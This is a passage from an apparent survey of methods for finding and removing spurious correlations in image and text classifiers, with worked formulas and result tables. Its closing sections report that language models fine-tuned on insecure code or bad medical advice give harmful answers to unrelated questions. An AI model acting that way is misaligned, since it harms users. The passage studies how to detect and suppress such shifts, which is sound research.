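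For the deep network, SpRAy revealed an unexpected group among the aeroplane pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence of an aeroplane. Padding the pictures differently strongly changed its output. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all twenty classes without noticing this, which is good evidence that grouping them helps.

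Nobody had planted either cue, so these are real discoveries, but that also means nobody knows how many other cues SpRAy missed. Both cues were fairly common, whereas a mark on only three training pictures would produce at most three unusual maps, which a person could easily overlook.

### Components of a class

ImageNet has a thousand classes, far more than PASCAL VOC. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all of them in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) by analysing the network's internal activations before looking at any maps.

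The last hidden layer of their ResNet-50 gives 2,048 numbers φⱼ(x) for an image x. The score for class k is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant:

score(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ(x) + b

For each training image of the class, Neuhaus and colleagues listed the 2,048 products wⱼφⱼ(x) and subtracted the class average. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions v₁, v₂ and so on in which these lists vary most. If d(x) is an image's difference from the average, component l contributes

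αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · d(x))

to the score, and all the contributions together with a constant add up to the score exactly. With only two numbers per image, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a difference of (3, 1), the contribution would be 1.4 × 2.6, or 3.64.

This can isolate a cue that appears in part of a class. For example, a bird feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures. These pictures differ from the rest in a consistent direction, which one component captures.

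A person cannot inspect 2,048 components for each class, so a program narrows them down. For each of the 128 components with the largest variance, it starts from a plain grey image and adjusts the pixels to maximize αₗ, within a limit on the total change. It then keeps the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class. If the network confidently classifies an image of a bird feeder as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that answer. The researchers used an adversarially trained network because an ordinary one would produce images that look like noise.

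For each of the ten components, a machine learning researcher looked at the generated image and at the five training pictures with the largest αₗ, along with heat maps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five pictures contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas away from the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 marked components and rejected 15, which left 322 in 230 classes. The spurious cues included graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for koalas and jets of water for fireboats.

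### Photographs with the cue but not the object

To test whether ordinary networks rely on the same things, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages by αₗ. Among the 625 highest-ranked pictures that the robust network had assigned to a class, they looked for those that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class even though the class object was absent. They found 77 such pictures for hummingbirds and 179 for freight cars. Some of the "hummingbirds" were bees on a feeder, although ImageNet has a class for bees.

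They then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Two people confirmed that each photograph shows the cue without the object. They score a network by its AUC, the chance that it gives a class a higher probability on a real test image of that class than on one of these photographs. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes, before and after a correction called SpuFix.

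| Network and training data | Accuracy (%) | AUC | Accuracy with SpuFix (%) | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 57.4 | 0.630 | 56.8 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-1k | 84.8 | 0.803 | 84.8 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | 81.1 | 0.850 | 81.1 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet-1k | 87.1 | 0.882 | 87.1 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k then 1k | 86.0 | 0.917 | 85.9 | 0.925 |
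| ViT-L, CLIP pretraining on LAION-2B | 88.2 | 0.912 | 88.2 | 0.914 |

An AUC of 0.630 means that in 37% of comparisons, a picture of a cue alone, such as a feeder without a bird, scored higher than a picture of the class. Training first on ImageNet-21k raised the ViT-B's AUC from 0.850 to 0.917, perhaps because that dataset has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders. For some classes, such as flagpoles, networks with this extra training still relied strongly on the cue.

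The AUC probably overstates how often these cues mislead networks, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four, which may have lowered its AUC. But a different robust ResNet-50, not used in the selection, had an AUC of only 0.651, so selection is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

SpuFix subtracts the contribution of each spurious component whenever that contribution is positive:

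corrected score = score − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

To correct another network without retraining it, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in its last hidden layer that varies most closely with αₗ across the class's training images, and remove the positive part along that direction. The robust network lost 0.6 points of accuracy, which they consider partly an improvement. In some test pictures of an ice hockey puck, for example, cropping has removed the puck, so the network could only have been right because of the surroundings. For the ordinary networks in the table, the correction barely reduced accuracy, but it raised the AUC by only 0.002 to 0.025.

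### Noise on highlighted regions

Two years earlier, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched 232 ImageNet classes using single units of a robust ResNet-50. For each class, they chose the five units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the class score on average. Five crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each of the 1,160 units from heat maps and the images that activated it most. For 160 units across 93 classes, most workers decided that the unit responded to the background or a separate object.

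A unit with a large average contribution usually responds to something that most pictures of the class share, whereas principal components pick out differences between the pictures. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to the same network, the top five units for hummingbirds responded to similar pictures and did not reveal the feeder. They report that the single-unit method found more spurious features in ImageNet, 630 compared with their 322. Their criteria were stricter, however, because they wanted only cues that could produce the answer by themselves.

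Singla and Feizi tested whether a standard ResNet-50 used the regions that the units highlighted. They took the 65 pictures of a class to which a unit responded most strongly, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the highlighted region, and measured the drop in accuracy. Noise on the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters lowered accuracy by 41.54 percentage points, which is 27 of the 65 pictures. Noise on the keys around a space bar lowered it by 46.15 points. For drakes, noise on any of the spurious regions lowered accuracy by over 40 points, while noise on a core region lowered it by less than 5. Across four standard networks and all the classes, they found no significant difference between the effects of noise on spurious and core regions.

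These drops don't prove that the network relied on the fingers. A plaster is usually on a finger, so the noise may have spread onto the plaster. Noise is also an unfamiliar pattern that can disrupt a network. The neighbouring keys may not be a spurious cue for a space bar, since a person would need them too.

The photographs in Spurious ImageNet avoid these problems, but they test whether the cue alone is enough for a network to predict the class, rather than whether the network does worse without the cue, as noise does. These results can differ because a network could use fingers to help it recognise a plaster without classifying every hand as one.

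### Fewer features to inspect

In an ordinary network, the score for a class depends on all 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer, so a person who checks five or ten features sees only part of what the network uses. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the hidden layers of a trained network but replaced its final layer with one that uses far fewer features. To train the new layer, they added a penalty on its weights β to the loss:

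λ × [ (1 − a)/2 × Σ β² + a × Σ |β| ]

The second sum pushes many weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 74.03% to 72.24% when the new layer used 20 to 30 features per class. With only the ten features with the largest weights in each class, the new layer still reached 69.78%, while the original layer fell to 58.46%. A person who examines the top ten features therefore learns more about the network with the new layer.

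In a user study of about 1,000 tasks, people on Mechanical Turk saw pictures of five features that a network used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. They guessed which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability for that class. They were right 63.02% of the time with the new layer and 35.61% with the original one, barely above the 33.33% expected from guessing. This shows that people could predict the network's choices, but it doesn't show that they could find an unwanted cue.

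To look for unwanted cues, Wong and colleagues showed people pictures from two classes that activated the same feature. They asked what the pictures had in common and whether it was part of each object or its surroundings. The researchers confirmed some of the answers by editing photographs. Adding a chain-link fence made the network predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel".

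Debiased-BERT is a network that flags toxic comments, and its developers had trained it to stop treating mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity. Using the new final layer, the researchers found that it instead treated these mentions as a sign that a comment was not toxic. Words for identity groups made up 43% of the words in the word clouds for the features that indicated a comment was not toxic. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed the network's answer to "not toxic" 74.4% of the time with the new final layer and 62.2% of the time with the original, so replacing the layer had not created the problem.

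### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, located cues by leaving out parts of the picture. A vision transformer of the type they used divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and treats each as a token. It can process any number of tokens, so the researchers could drop a patch completely. Painting the patch grey, as some older methods do, adds a shape that may affect the answer. The influence of patch k is

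Δₖ = confidence with all patches − confidence without patch k

where "confidence" is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. ImageNet's test pictures come with boxes that people have drawn around the objects, so a program can compare influence inside and outside the box:

index = largest Δₖ outside the box / largest Δₖ inside the box

Suppose a network is 90% confident in its answer. Dropping a patch with a watermark lowers this to 60%, while dropping the most influential patch of the object lowers it only to 80%. The index is then 0.3/0.1, or 3. Any value above 1 means that the most influential patch in the image lies outside the box.

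Kang and colleagues compared three transformers with the same architecture but different training. They excluded 11,221 pictures in which the box covered almost everything. On the 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly, the average index was 0.64 for a network trained on labels, 0.68 for MAE, which was first trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, and 0.35 for DINO. Training evidently affects how much a network relies on the surroundings.

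The averages were higher on pictures that at least one network had misclassified, at 0.94, 0.84 and 0.83 for the three networks in the same order. The researchers conclude that networks generally rely less on spurious features when they are right, but their results only partly support this. They also computed a version of the index that compares average influence instead of maximum influence. It was lower on misclassified pictures for two of the three networks (0.51 against 0.54 for the one trained on labels, and 0.49 against 0.61 for MAE). For the same two networks, the original index was also lower on misclassified pictures when the object covered more than 80 patches.

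Small objects also complicate the results. Among correctly classified pictures, space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls had the three highest averages for all three networks, between 2.56 and 4.99. A ping-pong ball may fit inside a single patch, in which case nearly everything that could help identify it is outside the box. Kang and colleagues examined several hundred high-scoring pictures and also found badly drawn boxes and classes that are almost identical. But some of the pictures had watermarks that clearly influenced the answer, much like the horse tag. The researchers acknowledge that they have not checked the index against known spurious associations.

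### Changing one property of a generated picture

All these searches use existing photographs, in which many properties vary together. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) instead uses an image generator to change one property at a time. Its program, Detect, uses StyleGAN, a generator whose pictures depend on thousands of adjustable internal values called channels. Ideally each channel controls one property, such as the lighting or whether a person wears glasses, but in practice some properties change together.

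Detect generates a face and uses gradients to find the channels that most affect the classifier's score. It changes each channel by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the score, and keeps the change if the score drops by more than 40%. A vision-language model then compares the original and edited faces, using a third image that shows where they differ, and judges whether the property the classifier should detect has changed. If a glasses classifier's score drops sharply when only the eyebrows change, Detect reports the eyebrows as a spurious feature.

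Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers for glasses. The ResNet-50 had 99.70% accuracy, and SWAG, a vision transformer they had chosen for its reported robustness, had 99.17%. They scored each classifier by the share of influential channels that control something relevant to glasses. The ResNet-50 scored 0.65 and SWAG scored 0.41. The ResNet-50 responded to eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG responded more to face width and lighting.

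The comparison is less certain than these scores suggest. The researchers counted only channels that affected more than one picture, which kept 415 of 548 influential changes for the ResNet-50 but only 168 of 524 for SWAG. The paper also lists 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels for SWAG but only 60 in total, possibly because some channels counted as relevant in one picture and spurious in another.

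They also ran their own version of SpRAy on a glasses classifier. Its heat maps formed no clear groups and mostly highlighted the area around the glasses. The maps would highlight that area whether the network used the glasses or the eyebrows, so they could not show which it used, whereas changing only the eyebrows can. However, neither classifier had a planted cue, so this comparison doesn't show how many spurious features either method misses.

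### Cues that people cannot recognise

These searches end with a person, or a vision-language model, naming what the pictures show. Singla and Feizi warn that their search might miss signals that have no location in the picture, because heat maps cannot display them. Wong and colleagues found that generated images of an ordinary network's features are often hard to understand, possibly because the network relies on faint signals like those Ilyas and colleagues studied. Because of this difficulty, the main examples in Wong and colleagues' paper also come from adversarially trained networks.

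Using a robust network makes the features easier to recognise, but it can hide a faint cue. Singla and Feizi's network had trained against changes with a length of up to 3. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is enough to cancel a random pattern that changes every value by two brightness steps:

(2/255) × √150,528 ≈ 3.0

Neuhaus and colleagues showed that cues found in a robust network carry over to ordinary ones. But searching the robust network doesn't reveal cues that only ordinary networks use. A network trained to resist small input changes is unlikely to learn a pattern made of such changes, while an ordinary network trained on the same pictures might rely on it.

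The methods that locate influential regions should work better for small cues. If an ordinary transformer relied on one altered pixel in a corner, dropping the patch containing it would change the answer, and that patch's high index would point to the corner even if nobody had noticed the pixel. SpRAy could group the heat maps as it did for the blue strips. But noise or a compression trace covers the whole picture, so dropping one of 196 patches removes only about 0.5% of it, and the network would usually still recognise the pattern from the rest.

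Component analysis could in principle reveal a diffuse cue if researchers applied it to an ordinary network without using the generated images. One component might then rank the training pictures by how strongly they carry the cue. The top five pictures would seem to have nothing in common, but a program could check whether the top few hundred came from the same camera or had the same compression setting. As with spectral signatures, the cue would have to be fairly common in the class to stand out.

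Detect could also be adapted, since it ranks channels by their effect on the score before anyone looks at an image. But it currently changes each channel enough to make a visible difference, and the generator would have to be able to reproduce the trace.

The cues that these six studies report are all visible to someone who knows where to look. The closest tests of less visible cues are the controlled experiments on explanation tools, in which the researchers chose the cue themselves. Adebayo and colleagues used a blurred background, and Cardozo and colleagues used noise across the whole image.

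## Looking for the cue in the training data and the weights

An engineer can sometimes weaken a spurious association even if nobody can recognise the cue. One option is to remove the training examples that contribute most to the association. Another is to look for the change it makes to the network's weights.

### Cues too weak to sort by

Many methods for reducing reliance on a cue begin by identifying which training examples carry it. A common way is to train a network briefly and note which examples it gets wrong. In Waterbirds, where 95% of each kind of bird appears over the matching background, the misclassified examples are mostly birds over the other background.

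Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, built datasets on which this sorting fails. From CelebA they took 5,000 women without glasses, 2,500 men with glasses and 2,500 men without, and trained a network to tell men from women. (These numbers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the share of men with glasses as only 10%.) In this dataset, glasses always indicate a man, but many men have none, so the network has to learn faces as well. Men with and without glasses are then about equally easy for it to classify, and its errors don't reveal which men wear glasses. The network still relies on glasses, and its accuracy on women with glasses falls considerably.

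Mulchandani and Kim describe such a cue as weak compared with the core feature. They consider a cue weaker if it appears in fewer examples, takes up less of the picture, lies away from the centre or varies more.

### Marks on easy and hard examples

They suspected that some marked examples matter much more than others, depending on how hard the core feature is to learn. To measure difficulty, they trained a network for a few epochs and computed

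difficulty(x) = ‖p(x) − y‖

where p(x) lists the probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, an image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.9 has a difficulty of 0.14. If the probability is 0.3, the difficulty is 0.99.

The researchers scored the original CIFAR-10 images in this way. They then drew a vertical line through the centre of 100 training images from one class, which is 2% of the class and 0.2% of the dataset. To see whether a new network had learned this cue, they added the line to test images of another class. The network classified almost none of these test images as the marked class when the 100 training images were the easiest in their class, and almost all of them when the training images were the hardest.

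The network learned the line from the easy images in the first few epochs but later stopped relying on it. With the hard images, its reliance on the line stayed the same or grew.

The loss function suggests an explanation. With the standard loss, p(x) − y is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw class scores, so it determines how strongly an image changes the weights. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the image hardly changes the weights that respond to the line. At a probability of 0.3, the gradient is 70 times as large. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' linear model, in which a rare cue gets weight only because it accounts for error that the core feature leaves. Yang and colleagues marked images at random, so the number of images they needed is an average over easy and hard ones.

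The effect also appeared in text. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Mulchandani and Kim removed all examples with negation words and added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. They then added "never" to test pairs from the other two classes and measured accuracy on them. Accuracy was 67.42% when no training example had the word, 55.22% when the easiest 100 had it and 1.04% when the hardest 100 had it. The easy examples therefore contributed to the spurious correlation, though much less than the hard ones, whereas the paper concludes that easy examples do not contribute.

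Some of the hardest examples may have the wrong label. If a picture labelled "deer" shows a horse, the network can fit that label only by memorising the picture or using the line. In NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim similarly suggests that the most difficult examples can be noisy and ambiguous. *Data Pruning* (2026) found that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing examples by this difficulty score gave results similar to removing the mislabelled ones first.

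### Removing the hardest examples

Mulchandani and Kim first tested removal on pictures of men with glasses, using their knowledge of who wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of these pictures greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses without reducing overall accuracy much. Removing the easiest 97% did not help.

If nobody knows the cue, the procedure is:

1. Train a network for a few epochs (10 of 25 for CelebA, for example) and compute the difficulty of every training example.
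2. In each class, remove the same share of examples, taking the hardest first.
3. Train a new network on the rest.

This works only if the hardest examples include enough that have the cue. In the weak-cue datasets, examples with the cue were spread evenly over the range of difficulty, so the hardest tenth of a class contained about a tenth of them. Those hard examples also contribute most to the association.

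On CelebA, the researchers again improved accuracy on women with glasses by removing a small share of the hardest images, without knowing which images showed glasses. They also used Hard ImageNet, whose pictures of skis and dog sleds often show the same snow, people and trees. Removing between 4% and 20% of the images reduced the share of dog sleds that the network misclassified as skis. The paper gives these results only as plots.

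Yang and colleagues had trouble deleting a learned pattern without retraining from scratch. Pruning the hardest examples and training a new network avoids this problem, because the new network is never trained on the removed examples. But pruning would often miss a cue as rare as theirs. If three images carry the cue and their difficulty is random, removing the hardest 10% leaves all three in place 73% of the time. Pruning also wouldn't remove a pixel or noise pattern that appears in every training image.

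### Worst-group accuracy

To compare pruning with other methods, Mulchandani and Kim used worst-group accuracy. This measure divides the test examples into groups by class and cue, and takes the lowest accuracy of any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g)

Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. Suppose a network correctly classifies 99% of the birds on their usual background, which make up 95% of the data, and 60% of the birds in each of the two groups with the unusual background. Its average accuracy is about 97%, but its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

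The comparison used Waterbirds and the original MultiNLI, where the cues are strong. A strong cue makes an example easy even if its core feature is hard, so the hardest examples are mostly those without the cue. Removing them would strengthen the spurious association. The researchers therefore used labels that mark which examples contain the cue, and pruned only the hardest examples that had it.

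The table gives percentages. JTT gives more weight to examples that an earlier network got wrong. Group DRO focuses on the group with the highest loss. DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced data, and PDE expands the training data gradually. Only the last four methods use cue labels in the training data, although JTT uses cue labels to choose its settings.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
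|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.81 | 98.10 | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 78.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.0 | 93.2 | 77.7 | 81.4 |
| DFR | 90.2 | 97.0 | 71.5 | 82.5 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 92.4 | – | – |
| Pruning | 90.93 | 92.48 | 75.88 | 81.07 |

The paper calls these results state-of-the-art, but Group DRO did better on MultiNLI, and the lead over PDE on Waterbirds is within the reported variation. Pruning also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by more than five points.

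It is unclear how much the difficulty score contributed on Waterbirds, since the researchers also made the two classes equal in size. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports 92.67% worst-group accuracy from training on a random, group-balanced tenth of the data. That method also needs cue labels, but no difficulty score.

### The cost of discarding hard examples

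Pruning, like the backdoor detector of Khaddaj and colleagues, can discard legitimate pictures, such as those of a rare breed. If the cue is strong, pruning can also make the network rely more on the cue.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measured this on ten datasets with known cues. They kept 40% of each dataset, choosing the examples at random or by the same difficulty score. Keeping the easiest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than keeping random ones on nine of the ten datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 30.2% with the easiest examples, 58.2% with random ones and 74.6% with the hardest. But on a hair-classification task from CelebA the order was reversed, and accuracy was 79.0% with the easiest, 58.9% with random ones and 38.3% with the hardest.

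These tests removed 60% of the data, far more than the small shares that Mulchandani and Kim recommend for weak cues. Still, the results point to a problem for an engineer who does not know the cue and so may not know how strong it is. Removing the hardest examples can help if the cue is weak but do harm if it is strong. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) also report that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

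In a separate test, Dharmasiri and colleagues kept only a very small share of each dataset. When they kept the hardest examples, worst-group accuracy was sometimes very low, and it rose when they skipped the hardest 3%. So the very hardest examples may be mostly noise, while slightly easier ones are worth keeping.

Memorization-guided de-biasing tries to solve the problem by scoring the cue and the core feature separately. The first network gives more weight to whatever it already fits easily, so it depends mainly on the cue. The second network is trained with the first one's log-probabilities added to its own scores, so learning the cue again barely lowers its loss. Each network's average loss on an example gives one of the two scores. Using these scores to select a tenth of the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.91% on Waterbirds without cue labels. But the method needs the first network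 to learn the cue quickly, which may not happen if the cue is weak.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, identifies the examples without the cue after training. The idea is that the network classifies examples with the cue by a shared rule and fits the others one by one, so a fixed change to the inputs reverses more of its answers on examples without the cue. Giving those examples more influence raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups. This method too relies on a strong cue to separate the examples.

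### The strongest direction in a weight change

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow dataset can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to general questions. The training examples were written as if by someone hiding malicious intent. When the same code was presented as serving an educational purpose, the wider change did not appear. The narrow task had therefore become associated with a persona, a general manner of responding. As in subliminal learning, the changed behaviour can appear even when the test questions contain no cue.

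Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, looked for the persona in the weight change ΔW, which is a weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the same matrix before it. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular vectors vᵢ and uᵢ have length one. An input along vᵢ changes the output along uᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of that effect. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so an input of length one changes the output by at most σ₁.

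Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that fine-tuning changed its weights by

ΔW = [2.4, −0.8; 3.2, 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. An input of (1, 0) changes the output by (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. An input of (0, 1) changes it by (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The two changes are at right angles, so σ₁ is 4, v₁ is (1, 0) and u₁ is (0.6, 0.8). The strongest part is [2.4, 0; 3.2, 0]. If this is the persona, subtracting it leaves [0, −0.8; 0, 0.6], the change needed for the task.

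The method, called GRASP, does not subtract this part from the finished model. It discards the fine-tuned weights, keeps u₁ and v₁ for each matrix, and fine-tunes the original model again. At every step it removes the component along u₁v₁ᵀ from the gradient g:

g ← g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ

If g is [1, 2; 2, −1], then u₁ᵀgv₁ is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.2. The corrected gradient is [−0.32, 2; 0.24, −1], which has no component along the persona's direction. The model still uses that direction as it did before fine-tuning, which may preserve useful knowledge. Older methods remove the direction from the model's internal signals, so they can also remove that knowledge.

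The correction is exact for plain gradient descent but only approximate for AdamW, the optimiser used in the experiments. In a check on 196 matrices, it reduced the share of the weight change along the removed direction from 0.718 to 0.015 on average.

### When the strongest direction is the persona

A theorem gives conditions under which u₁ and v₁ match the persona's true directions, u_S and v_S. It treats each example's gradient as a persona part plus a task part and makes three assumptions:

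- **Coherence:** every example pushes the weights towards the persona along the same directions, with average strength a.
- **Complexity:** the average task push, of size ‖μ‖, has about equal strength in m different directions. Insecure code, for example, includes many kinds of vulnerability. Individual examples also vary randomly, by an amount s.
- **Surprise:** a is much larger than ‖μ‖ and than s/√N, where N is the number of examples. The original model did not expect the persona to accompany the task, so learning the combination takes a large change.

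Under these assumptions,

|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(a√m) − C × s/(a√N)

for some constant C. The left side is 1 for a perfect match. The ‖μ‖ term is an error from the task itself, which more data cannot reduce, though it is smaller for a varied task or a surprising persona. The last term comes from random differences between examples and shrinks as the dataset grows. With ‖μ‖ at a fifth of a and 16 task directions, the task error is 0.1, so the match is at least 0.9 before allowing for randomness.

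When the correlation is natural (the original model already associates the persona with the task), a is small. If ‖μ‖ is twice a, the task error with 16 directions is 1, and the right side is zero or less. The left side is never negative, so the inequality holds for any direction and gives no information about the persona.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call this "a feature, not a bug", because the theorem applies only when the persona dominates. But the algorithm removes the strongest direction whether or not it belongs to the persona. In the two-by-two example, reducing the persona's strength from 4 to 0.5 would make the task's direction the strongest, and GRASP would remove what the engineer wanted the model to learn. The researchers suggest checking for a clear gap between the singular values, but a simple task that uses only one direction could also produce such a gap.

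The theorem also covers only some spurious associations. A model trained on many photographs may already assign a high probability to grass under a horse, so the theorem would not cover that association.

### Three fine-tuning experiments

In the largest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion weights on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it eight general questions 100 times each. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers among coherent answers and among all answers. The task score is the percentage of coding requests for which the model wrote vulnerable code, as it was trained to do. "Labelled direction" means the researchers found the direction by comparing answers already marked as harmful or harmless. CAFT-PCA is an older method that removes labelled directions from the model's internal signals during training.

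| Method | Harmful, coherent answers | Harmful, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT-PCA | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

The high task score suggests that the direction GRASP removed was not essential to the task. Finding no harmful answers in 800 is strong evidence of a large reduction, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. GRASP needed a third epoch to come close to the task score that ordinary fine-tuning reached in about two.

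The next experiment used a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 7,049 conversations containing bad medical advice. GRASP reduced harmful answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5% of coherent answers. The model still followed the style of the medical training data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning (2.28 on a scale of 0 to 5). Removing the same direction from the internal signals of the finished model lowered the harmful share to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 questions.

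The third dataset, the only one written by people, contained 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Before fine-tuning, the average probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics was 0.336. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.473 and GRASP to 0.397, so GRASP prevented just over half of the shift. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the financial advice worse than the original model's, which scored 1.69 out of 5. The score was 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 after GRASP, a difference that the paper reports as an improvement.

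In all three experiments, the researchers knew which unwanted behaviour to measure, and they chose datasets that plausibly met the theorem's assumptions. The results show that the strongest direction can be worth removing, but they don't show that someone could work out what an unfamiliar direction means.

### A smaller dataset or a direction to interpret

After pruning, the engineer has a smaller dataset and a new network, but no description of the cue. The removed examples are unlikely to reveal a weak cue, because it appears in them about as often as in the examples that remain. Kim suggests using the method to find out whether a spurious association exists, but this also requires a suitable test. If the engineer has no test examples of women with glasses, accuracy may look much the same before and after pruning.

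For each weight matrix, GRASP gives a pair of vectors, which are only lists of numbers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the vectors and using subject knowledge to decide whether to remove them. An engineer could compare the model's answers with and without them, but would still have to choose questions that reveal the difference. *Watch the Weights* (2025) also analyses weight differences without the training data, to monitor fine-tuned language models for hidden capabilities and risks.

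The methods also suit different kinds of cue. Pruning works only when some examples lack the cue, so it would not separate insecure code from a persona present in every example. GRASP assumes that every example pushes the weights towards the persona. A cue in 100 of 50,000 examples would probably change the weights too little to be the strongest direction in the total weight change, even if the network relied on the cue whenever it appeared.
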